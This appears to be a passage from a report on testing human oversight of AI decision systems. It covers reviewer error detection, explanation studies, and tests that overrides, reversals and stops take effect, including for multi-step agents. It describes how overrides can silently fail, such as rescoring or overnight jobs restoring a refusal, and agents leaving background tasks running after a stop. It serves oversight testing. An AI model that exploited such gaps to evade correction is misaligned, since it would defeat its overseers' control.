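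Reviewers who know that a file may contain a planted error will probably look harder than usual. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* reports a trial in which 50 doctors knew that the researchers were studying AI's influence on their decisions, but did not know that the researchers were also comparing their decisions about a white male patient and a Black female patient. A bank can likewise choose not to tell its reviewers which errors it has planted. The reviewers will still know that they are using a test copy of the system, so they will probably do better than they do in everyday work.

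### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell a signal from noise. For the bank's reviewer, the signal is a wrong decision by the model:

hit rate = wrong decisions overridden / all wrong decisions

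false alarm rate = right decisions overridden / all right decisions

sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones has a d′ of 0, however often she overrides the model. The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every error.

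In a trial with 200 files, of which the model gets 40 wrong, the results might be:

| Model's decision | Overridden | Left to stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Right | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The hit rate is 22/40 = 0.55 and the false alarm rate is 16/160 = 0.10. Sensitivity is 0.13 − (−1.28) = 1.41, so the reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones to a useful extent. The model alone is right in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. With the reviewers, 144 right decisions remain and 22 wrong ones become right, which makes 83%. (This assumes that overriding a wrong decision always corrects it. That is true when the choice is "approve" or "refuse," but a doctor can replace a wrong insulin dose with another wrong dose.)

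The reviewers overrode 38 files, or 19%. If they had picked 38 files at random, they would on average have fixed 7.6 errors and reversed 30.4 correct decisions, lowering accuracy to 68.6%.

But the improvement from 80% to 83% could easily be due to chance. The reviewers corrected 22 wrong decisions and overturned 16 correct ones, and McNemar's test gives (22 − 16)² / (22 + 16) = 0.95, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. The bank has evidence that its reviewers recognise many of the model's errors, but not yet that they make its decisions more accurate.

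The hit rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 40 files. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.69, so these reviewers would still fail a contract requiring them to catch eight out of ten errors. The bank would need about 380 files with errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and more if each reviewer judged many files, because one careless reviewer could account for a large share of the misses.

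### How often the model is wrong

A bank would hardly use a model that was wrong 20% of the time. If the model were wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewers kept the same hit and false alarm rates, accuracy would fall from 98% without them to 89.3% with them. They would correct about 1 decision in 100 and spoil almost 10. Reviewers improve accuracy only if the model's error rate is higher than

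false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + hit rate) = 0.10 / 0.65 = 15.4%

Reviewers might respond to a better model by overriding it less. The next table keeps their sensitivity at 1.41 and changes only how readily they override:

| How readily reviewers override | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, model wrong in 20% | Accuracy, model wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 0.26 | 0.02 | 83.6% | 96.6% |
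| As in the trial | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| Often | 0.76 | 0.24 | 75.9% | 75.9% |

The reviewers who catch the most errors have the lowest accuracy in both cases. A bank that rewarded staff for overriding could therefore end up with worse decisions. With the 2% model, even reviewers who rarely override it make decisions less accurate.

Accuracy may be the wrong goal, though, because it gives every mistake the same weight. An applicant who is wrongly refused could lose a house, while a false alarm might take the bank ten minutes to resolve if a colleague checks each override before it takes effect. With the 2% model and the trial's rates, only about one override in ten would be justified, so this check would be important.

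The low error rate also makes the trial harder to run. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth file has a reason to stay alert, but may stop looking if only every fiftieth file has one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The bank should therefore run part of the trial at the real error rate. At 2%, a reviewer would need to check 2,000 files to see 40 errors, which takes ten days at 200 files a day.

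### Whether explanations help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies reporting better decisions with explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either without it or with its help. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to agree with the AI.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Of the 1,626 online workers who took part, some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI correctly judged 84% of the reviews and correctly answered 65% of the logic questions. Workers who judged reviews received a bonus for judging more than 90% of them correctly, which they could not earn by copying the AI.

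On the beer reviews, workers without AI were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either the workers or the AI alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and logic questions, workers who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right (fewer false alarms) and worse when it was wrong (fewer hits). Averaging over both cases hides this difference. The explanations seem to have made workers less willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at judging when to disagree.

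The workers' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations made them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by one of the researchers and adjusted to the AI's confidence rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The group with explanations was not significantly more accurate. A bank that asked its reviewers whether they liked the explanations could easily conclude, wrongly, that the explanations improved their decisions.

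*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians on medical diagnoses, rather than online workers on beer reviews. The 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 American states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI and then six with it. The AI was systematically biased in three of the six. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image.

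| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased AI harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard AI improved them. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, with an estimated benefit of 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues did not find that explanations made people follow bad advice more often.

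Other medical studies report similarly small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with highlighted images as well, though the last increase was not statistically significant. In another study, 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above two other kinds for understanding, trust and satisfaction, although higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. The review classified only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

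Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

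It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same set-up and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
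| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This makes the group without AI worth paying for, because it shows how accurate reviewers are on their own. If they are less accurate than the model, the bank should not expect them to improve decisions just because they can override the model.

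The averages in this meta-analysis hide large differences between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain many of those differences. Most of the experiments also took place on platforms that their own researchers had built. A bank can reasonably conclude that explanations do not reliably help, but it cannot rule out that some explanation could help its own reviewers.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

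Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, later proposed that explanations help when they let people verify the AI's answer. An accurate explanation may not do this. For example, it may correctly show that the model relied on missed payments without letting the reviewer check whether those payments belong to another customer.

This account fits most of the results. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows where the AI found its evidence, but a clinician still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Highlighted words in a review can even discourage checking. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opened with a positive sentence but ended negatively. If only the first sentence was highlighted, a participant could easily stop reading there and accept the AI's wrong answer.

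Their results for book reviews fit less well, because explanations of the same kind as for the beer reviews improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books themselves and relied on it less after noticing a few. If so, the improvement depended on how easily people could check the answer without the explanation.

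Researchers need to classify explanations as verifiable or not before they know which ones helped. Otherwise, the claim that explanations help when they are verifiable will fit any result.

The bank could test the idea by adding another group to its trial. Next to "missed payments," reviewers in this group would see the dates of the payments, the name and birth date on the account, and a link to the record. If Fok and Weld are right, these reviewers should catch more of the refusals that rest on another customer's record. They should do no better on errors that the extra details do not help them check, such as the approval of an applicant whose job has ended. If they override more decisions of every kind, including correct ones, the extra details have only made them more suspicious.

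### Unfairness that no single file shows

A trial with planted errors requires each file to have a right answer, but discrimination may be visible only across many files. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested for such discrimination in decisions by 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

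First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. For the lending scenario, each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. For the hiring scenario, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

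Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, alone or with advice from a fair or a generic model. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic model could see that it gave extra credit for being male. The researchers also told these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic, discriminatory one. Their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination, and their choices shifted toward its advice. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Many professionals had biases of their own, with Germans tending to prefer German applicants and Italians preferring Italian ones, and the professionals also overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

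EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy design team, reported that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, so automation bias alone does not explain the result. EU Policy Lab (2025) later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair. Both summaries can be true if the overseers followed the fair and unfair models equally rarely.

The payment scheme may explain part of the result. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, so anyone who believed the generic model's predictions had a financial reason to follow them. But real lenders have similar incentives, and in interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Since both AI groups saw explanations, the experiment cannot isolate their effect. It does show that telling people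 about discrimination and displaying it on the screen may not be enough to stop it.

A bank can look for this problem by giving its reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality and comparing the final decisions. The two applications in a pair should go to different reviewers, or the reviewers will notice the test. Testing only the model's decisions would miss any bias that the reviewers add.

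### Ways to improve the hit rate

One possible remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the model's decision, so that she has to read the file herself. The bank also gets a record of her independent judgement, which shows how often she gives up a right answer after seeing the model's decision.

Deciding first takes longer, and a reviewer may become attached to her first answer and reject good advice. Studies that only compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice can't show whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. The neurosurgeons all answered without the AI before they saw its prediction, so there was no group that saw the prediction immediately. The bank can compare the two orders by randomly assigning reviewers to them. If deciding first helps reviewers catch wrong decisions, d′ should be higher in that group. If hits and false alarms are both higher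 but d′ is the same, those reviewers are only more willing to override.

Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, the screen showed only the evidence for its answer. When it was unsure, the screen also showed evidence for the alternative. Workers agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Workers who doubted an answer still had to find the right one, which is harder, and they also had to spot the cases where the AI was confident but wrong. Sterz and colleagues report that training helps overseers in some studies but not consistently.

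A bank could instead choose more carefully which files people review. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 7 (28%) of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, but on only 1 (4%) of the other 25. At the hit and false alarm rates from the bank's trial, reviewers improve accuracy only when the AI's error rate is above 15.4%, so they would improve it in the first group and reduce it in the second.

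However, this would miss the refusal based on another customer's record, because its score of 0.75 or more is well above the limit of 0.50. The bank would need a separate flag for records whose name or birth date does not match the application. It may also be legally required to have a person consider every refusal, whatever the effect on average accuracy.

Another approach is to give people and the AI different parts of the task. The model could calculate the debt ratio while the reviewer confirms that the records belong to the applicant. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant, so the approach is promising but has little evidence behind it.

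One simpler improvement is better guidance on when to override, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for. A rule such as "override if the birth dates do not match" takes almost no effort to write, and the bank can include it in the next trial.

### Checklists and experiments

A small lender might still prefer a checklist. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues give the example of a checklist item on whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI outputs too much. A lender could satisfy that item with a single slide in a training course, regardless of how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch.

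Adding more items does not solve the problem, because the list has no natural end. It could specify, for example, the reviewer's skills and the maximum length of her shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. A bank can guard against this by writing down its pass mark before the trial.

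Checklists can also include measurements. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which covers explanations in medical AI, suggests comparing the main inputs behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its incorrect ones. This could reveal a pattern that reviewers should watch for, but it does not measure whether they notice it. To measure that, a bank could add the item "Reviewers' hit and false alarm rates in the last trial, with the number of files."

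Gaube and colleagues organise the work more systematically, in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They separate the task, such as deciding on loans with an AI, from the oversight of that task. Oversight can have three layers. In real-time oversight, a reviewer corrects single decisions. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many decisions and may lead to retraining the model. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. At the bank, a reviewer might catch one mixed-up record, while an analyst with a month of data could more easily discover that the model favours men.

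They also describe three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires people to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. The reviewers in the example trial achieve error detection to some degree. They would achieve synergy only if their 83% were a real improvement on both the model's 80% and the score of the group without AI.

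The framework is particularly useful for finding out why the reviewers missed 18 errors. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful monitoring and intervention, and the bank can interview reviewers after the trial and sort each miss accordingly:

| Condition | What might have gone wrong | What the bank could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The screen did not show whose record it was | Display the name and birth date |
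| The reviewer detects it | The birth date was on a tab that she had no time to open | Flag mismatches automatically |
| She interprets it correctly | She saw the mismatch and took it for a typing error | Train reviewers with past cases |
| She is able to act | She knew the refusal was wrong but needed a manager's signature | Give her the authority |
| The intervention is feasible | The refusal letter had already gone out | Hold letters until the review is complete |

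In the last two rows, the reviewer recognised the error. The trial should therefore record separately whether she thinks a decision is wrong and whether she overrides it. Otherwise the bank might send reviewers on a training course when the obstacle is the need for a manager's signature.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template is helpful for design, but a completed one only describes how oversight should work. They did not measure whether people who use the template catch more errors, and they list evaluating oversight as an open problem.

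How long a test takes depends on what the bank wants to find out. Reviewing 200 files at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, or less than two hours each for ten reviewers. Even a small lender can manage that, and it would expose a team that catches hardly any errors. Comparing two explanation screens takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 0.55 to 0.65, the bank would need about 370 files with errors for each screen. If one file in five contained an error, reviewers would need to check 3,700 files in total, which would take more than 300 hours.

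A small bank should therefore measure its own reviewers' hit and false alarm rates and leave comparing explanation methods to providers, trade associations and researchers, who can pool results from several lenders. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often an organisation should repeat such tests. It seems reasonable to repeat the 17-hour trial after every major change to the model or the review team, with new files each time so that nobody can pass the test from memory.

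## Testing that an override takes effect

When a reviewer catches a wrong refusal and presses "approve," the applicant gets her loan only if the rest of the bank's software acts on that instruction. A tester can check this without assessing the reviewer's judgement, by entering an instruction and following it through each system to the bank's ledger and the letter sent to the applicant.

Article 14 of the AI Act lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, as well as stopping the system, and each needs its own test.

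### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

Even if a reviewer disregards the model's score and decides from the bank statements alone, the score may still affect the applicant, for example if the pricing software uses it to set the interest rate. To check for such effects, the tester makes two copies of an application in a test system and gives one a score of 0.20 and the other 0.80. A reviewer marks both as decided without the model and approves both. The interest rate, credit limit and letter should be identical.

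An override replaces the decision before it takes effect. The tester first lists every place that stores a copy of the decision. She then overrides a refusal and looks up the application in each place, using a fresh application for each column:

| Copy of the decision | Five minutes later | After the overnight job | After a change of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's screen | approve | approve | refuse |
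| Loan ledger | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Letter queue | approve | approve | refuse |
| Applicant's online account | refuse | refuse | refuse |

These invented results show three faults. The online account never receives overrides. The overnight job copies the model's refusal back into the ledger. A change of address makes the model score the application again, and its new refusal replaces the override everywhere. A tester who looked only at the reviewer's screen after five minutes would have found nothing wrong.

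An override should stand until someone with the authority to change it does so. If new information arrives, such as another missed payment, the software can send the file back to a reviewer, but it should not change the decision by itself. The tester should trigger every event that might restore the original decision, including a model update, a correction to the file and a recovery from backup. She should also override some approvals, since they may pass through different software from refusals.

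A reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect. The tester lets a refusal take full effect in the test system, including the letter and any report to a credit agency, then reverses it and lists the effects that remain. The bank can correct its ledger and send a second letter. It can also ask the agency to delete the report, though the tester should check that the agency's copy changes. But if the applicant was buying a house and the seller has found another buyer, offering her the loan won't get her the house. According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), not every change that a system makes to its surroundings is recoverable. The best protection against such effects is a delay. If the bank promises to hold refusal letters for a day, the tester checks that none is sent early.

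To test a stop, the tester starts a batch of 100 applications and halts the system after 37. Those 37 should each have a ledger entry and a letter, and the other 63 should be waiting for a person. Writing the entry and queueing the letter should form what ISO/IEC calls an atomic operation, meaning that the system does both or neither. The tester should repeat the stop at different moments, especially between those two actions, and then restart the batch to check that nobody gets two letters.

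The tester should also try the stop when the system is short of resources or its communications are failing. ISO/IEC list both among the causes of an "out of control state", which they define as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or carry out instructions. An overloaded system is more likely to need stopping, and it may lack the resources to respond.

### The two conditions in TS 8200

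Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions, which change its state. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, such as a monitoring program.

The hypothetical loan system fails both requirements. The reviewer cannot see the true state, because the screen shows "approve" while the ledger holds a refusal, and the reviewer's instruction does not last.

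ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the business, last long enough for testing, be observable, for example through logs, and be reachable through defined operations. For the bank, one state could be "overridden, letter not yet sent." If the software leaves this state after a tenth of a second, nobody can test it or correct a mistake.

The specification also provides a vocabulary for describing who can do what:

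- A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function.
- The *span of control* is the set of control points for a particular purpose. To override a refusal, the reviewer might need the decision field and the letter queue.
- A *transfer of control* hands control points from one controller to another. One party releases them (disengagement) and the other takes them over (engagement).
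- The *cost of control* covers the time, energy and other resources spent, together with effects on the surroundings.

When a reviewer opens a file, she should gain control of its decision field, and the scoring software should no longer be able to change it. Transferring the file to her does not by itself make these changes in the system. The tester can check for them by having the model score the file again while it is open. The tester can also have two reviewers open the file at once. If both can save a decision, the later one may overwrite the earlier one without either reviewer knowing.

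ISO/IEC note that a system that fails to reach the intended state can return to its original state, then retry or stay there. That is sensible for a machine, but for an overridden application it means returning to a refusal. If the connection drops as the reviewer presses "approve," the system could send the refusal letter she was trying to prevent. The tester should cut the connection at that moment and check that the screen shows the failure and the system holds the letter.

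TS 8200 covers both functional and non-functional testing of controllability. In software engineering, functional tests check what a system does, such as whether an override reaches the ledger. Non-functional tests check how well the system does it, such as how long the override takes or whether it still works with 500 users logged in.

The specification also includes retrospective validation, which in other regulated fields, such as drug manufacturing, means judging a process already in use by its accumulated records. The bank could compare every override from the past year with the final ledger entry and the letter. This would cover real conditions that no test system reproduces. It would miss any override attempt that the software failed to record, so the bank should also ask reviewers about those.

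ISO/IEC describe a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI task and one that allows it to be controlled. The second system therefore needs its own tests, because a provider's accuracy figures for the model are not evidence that an override works.

### Why a controllable system may still lack oversight

ISO/IEC rightly calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight," since nobody can oversee a system that doesn't follow instructions. But a system can be controllable and follow instructions even when nobody oversees it effectively.

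The first condition concerns only the system's own state. A screen that correctly shows "score 0.80, refused, letter due at 17:00" meets it, even if the score is based on another customer's missed payments. In that case, the reviewer can override the refusal but sees no reason to.

TS 8200 also does not require the controller to be human, so a bank could let one program correct another and call the arrangement controllable. That might work well, but it would not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

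The specification's idea of safety does not protect the applicant either. In one of its examples, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts a repayment risk. ISO/IEC treat this as a failure to operate as specified and add that such a failure does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a safe state, which excludes unwanted consequences, because the applicant did not want the refusal. A bank that uses the term "safe state" in a contract should say whose unwanted consequences count.

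### Fail-safe design in IEEE 7009

The tests so far assume that somebody gives an instruction and the system receives it. Fail-safe design covers what the system does when either of those doesn't happen. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. A stop command might never arrive, and cutting the motors could damage the drone or start a fire, so the project concentrated on making the drone retrace its path and land by itself. If the loan system lost its connection, a fail-safe response would be to hold all letters.

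IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, meant to give developers, users and regulators a baseline of methods and tools for designing them. IEEE (2024) approved it in May and published it in July of that year. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) explains that the standard is needed because systems can fail from environmental stress, an inadequate model of their environment, or worn components. The second of these applies to a loan model, whose representation of applicants can become inadequate.

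While IEEE was developing its *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it promised a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong." IEEE's summary of the published standard does not repeat that promise. A buyer whose supplier claims a "strong" rating should ask which clause of the standard defines it.

The *7009X Evidence Base* (2024), a list of literature used to develop the standard, is also public. Wallace, the group's chair, introduces the list in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. He writes that version 2.1 has 505 entries: 365 systematic syntheses of research, 70 individual empirical studies, 44 standards, 20 summaries and 6 of what he calls operational systems. Publishing such a list is good practice because outsiders can look for gaps in it.

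However, Wallace warns that a source may be on the list without having influenced the standard. The list also includes literature for the standard's first extension and sources that he added after the drafting. It therefore cannot show that a particular requirement is based on evidence, let alone that a product built to the standard fails safely, so the bank still needs results from its own system.

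The extension, P7009.1 (*Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*), deals more directly with human intervention. It will define capabilities that support interventions when a system behaves anomalously, as part of an organisation's safety management. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024 and lists it as active. The search terms for its literature include "near miss" and "root cause analysis," so the group seems to be looking at how organisations learn from incidents. Nobody can claim to comply with the standard until IEEE publishes it.

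### A time budget for intervention

An override that works perfectly is useless if it arrives after the harm. The reviewer has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system then has to settle, meaning that the new decision reaches every copy that matters. The requirement is:

notice + understand + decide + act + settle < time from the decision to the harm

Suppose the model refuses an application at 9:00 and the letter leaves at 17:00, which allows 480 minutes. The bank measures how long each step takes:

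| Step | Usual time (minutes) | Slow day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the file waits until the reviewer opens it | 180 | 300 |
| Understand: she reads it | 3 | 10 |
| Decide | 2 | 5 |
| Act: a manager countersigns | 30 | 120 |
| Settle: the approval reaches the ledger and the letter queue | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 275 | 495 |

On a usual day there are 205 minutes to spare, but on a slow day the letter goes out 15 minutes before the override takes effect. Reading and deciding take only 15 of the 495 minutes, so a clearer explanation on the screen would save very little time. Removing the countersignature would save two hours. The bank could also post the letters the next morning, and the only drawback would be a slightly later answer.

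The bank should time complete overrides, from the model's decision to the last copy, and look at the slowest ones. Adding up the slow times for each step overstates the delay, because the steps will seldom all be slow on the same day. It is worse to add up the averages, which hides the slow days when people get hurt.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester stops the system 60 times and it halts safely every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so a failure rate of nearly one in 20 is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. In general, after n trials without a failure:

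highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For a quick estimate, the tester can divide 3 by the number of trials.

To show a rate below 1%, she therefore needs 299 successful stops. If one fails and she repairs the fault, she has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested different software. A bank could instead decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

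The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the stop always fails during the one-hour overnight job, and an emergency is equally likely at any hour. The real failure rate is then 1 in 24, or about 4.2%, but 299 stops during office hours would all succeed. If the tester spread 299 stops randomly over the day and night, she would almost certainly test the stop during that hour at least once. With 60 stops, she would have an 8% chance of missing it.

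Repeating the same stop on the same batch also adds little, since software often behaves the same way under the same conditions. The tester should vary the time, the load, the applications and the reviewer's account, and run some trials on the live system or a very close copy. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which researchers injected faults into a robotic arm for catching space debris. The software monitors detected the faults, but the experiments also revealed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. A bank's test system can mislead in the same way if it has no overnight job.

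### Authority, time and penalties

An override button that works for a tester can also fail for a reviewer, because testers often log in with wider permissions than ordinary staff. At least some trials should use a reviewer's own account and follow the normal signature rules.

Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, among other things, to intervene, and that effort and economic cost affect whether an intervention is feasible. They also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Suppose a bank reviewer has to finish 200 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If every override requires a 15-minute report, each report takes as long as reviewing about six files. The bank could shorten the report or count each override as several files toward her target.

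A loan officer also needs protection if she overrides a decision in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, following the model is safer for her, because she is more likely to be blamed for a bad loan if she overrode the model to approve it. This protection should not cover someone who keeps overriding decisions because of applicants' race or sex, so a colleague still has to review the pattern of overrides.

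Adding a second reviewer is a common proposal, and the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. The effect depends on the rule for combining their judgements. With the rates from the example trial, and assuming that the two judge independently:

| Rule | Wrong decisions overridden | Right decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 55% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 80% | 19% |
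| Both have to agree | 30% | 1% |

A bank that requires a second signature to make oversight stricter would therefore leave more of the model's errors uncorrected. Two people with the same training and the same screen tend to miss the same errors, so the second rule would help less than the table suggests. Each may also leave the work to the other, as in the hiring case from Gaube and colleagues.

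It seems sensible to let any one reviewer stop the system but require two people to approve a restart, because an unnecessary stop usually causes some delay, while an unnecessary restart could repeat the harm.

### Systems too fast for a person

Some automated decisions take effect too quickly for people to stop them, however staff are organised. If a fraud model declines a card payment in a fifth of a second, the customer has been refused before anyone notices. A person can only intervene in advance, by setting limits, or afterwards, by reversing what can be reversed.

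Software can detect a problem and act on it. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitoring program checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker while the robot moves. People chose the required distance beforehand, using standards for robots that work alongside humans. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override.

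Limits need tests as well. If the bank lets a system offer loans of up to €5,000 without review, the tester submits one application for €5,000 and another for €5,001. She should also check the total offered per hour, because 400 offers of €5,000 could commit the bank to €2 million without exceeding the limit on any single loan. The bank therefore needs an hourly limit too.

A limit prevents only the harms that somebody foresaw. A cap on loan size, for example, won't stop a model from refusing everyone from one town. To catch that, the bank needs someone who watches the totals and has the authority to stop the system.

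### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. At the bank, an agent might collect an applicant's documents, request her credit record, write to her employer, update her file and draft the decision. By the time the reviewer sees the draft, the agent has already taken the other actions, and overriding the decision would not recall the letter to the employer.

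A reviewer could approve every step, but that is probably unwise. If an agent takes 40 steps and a proper check takes two minutes, she needs 80 minutes for each application and may well stop reading before the end. If only three of the steps are hard to undo (writing to the employer, reporting to the credit agency and sending the decision), she can check those in six minutes before approving them. The agent can do the rest alone, as long as the bank has tested that it can undo them.

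The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI agent that writes software, matches the agent's functions to the abilities in Article 14. Requiring a person to approve the release corresponds to the power to disregard or override. The Escape key, a rewind command and a setting that stops users from switching off permission requests correspond to intervention and stopping. This comparison is useful for finding missing functions, but it does not show how reliably the existing ones work. Rewinding suits software well because an earlier version of a file is easy to restore, but it would be much less useful for an agent that sends letters.

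The tester can adapt the earlier tests to an agent:

- *Approval points.* She leaves a request unanswered and checks that the agent waits. She then approves a letter and checks that the agent sends exactly the text she approved.
- *Stops.* She stops the agent during a step as well as between steps. No new step should begin, and any background tasks or other agents that it started should stop too. The log should show which steps are complete, which are half finished and which never began.
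- *Reversal.* She undoes the steps in reverse order and compares the file with a copy from before the run. If the agent changed an address and then requested records for the new address, restoring the address alone leaves the wrong records in the file.

Interactions between AI agents can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseeing such systems in real time may be infeasible. Oversight then has to rely mainly on limits set beforehand and actions that can be reversed.

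Agents also make representative testing harder. A batch program goes through the same steps every night, but an agent may take different steps for each application, so a stop could fail at different points. The tester should therefore draw tasks at random from the bank's real work, because 299 successful stops on the same application would be very weak evidence that a stop will work on the next application.

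## Checking what organisations do

A test shows what a bank's software and reviewers can do on that day, but an auditor has to rely mostly on records to find out what they do for the rest of the year. If the bank did not keep the right records, nobody can establish later whether a reviewer read a file before confirming a refusal.

### Policies, tests and results

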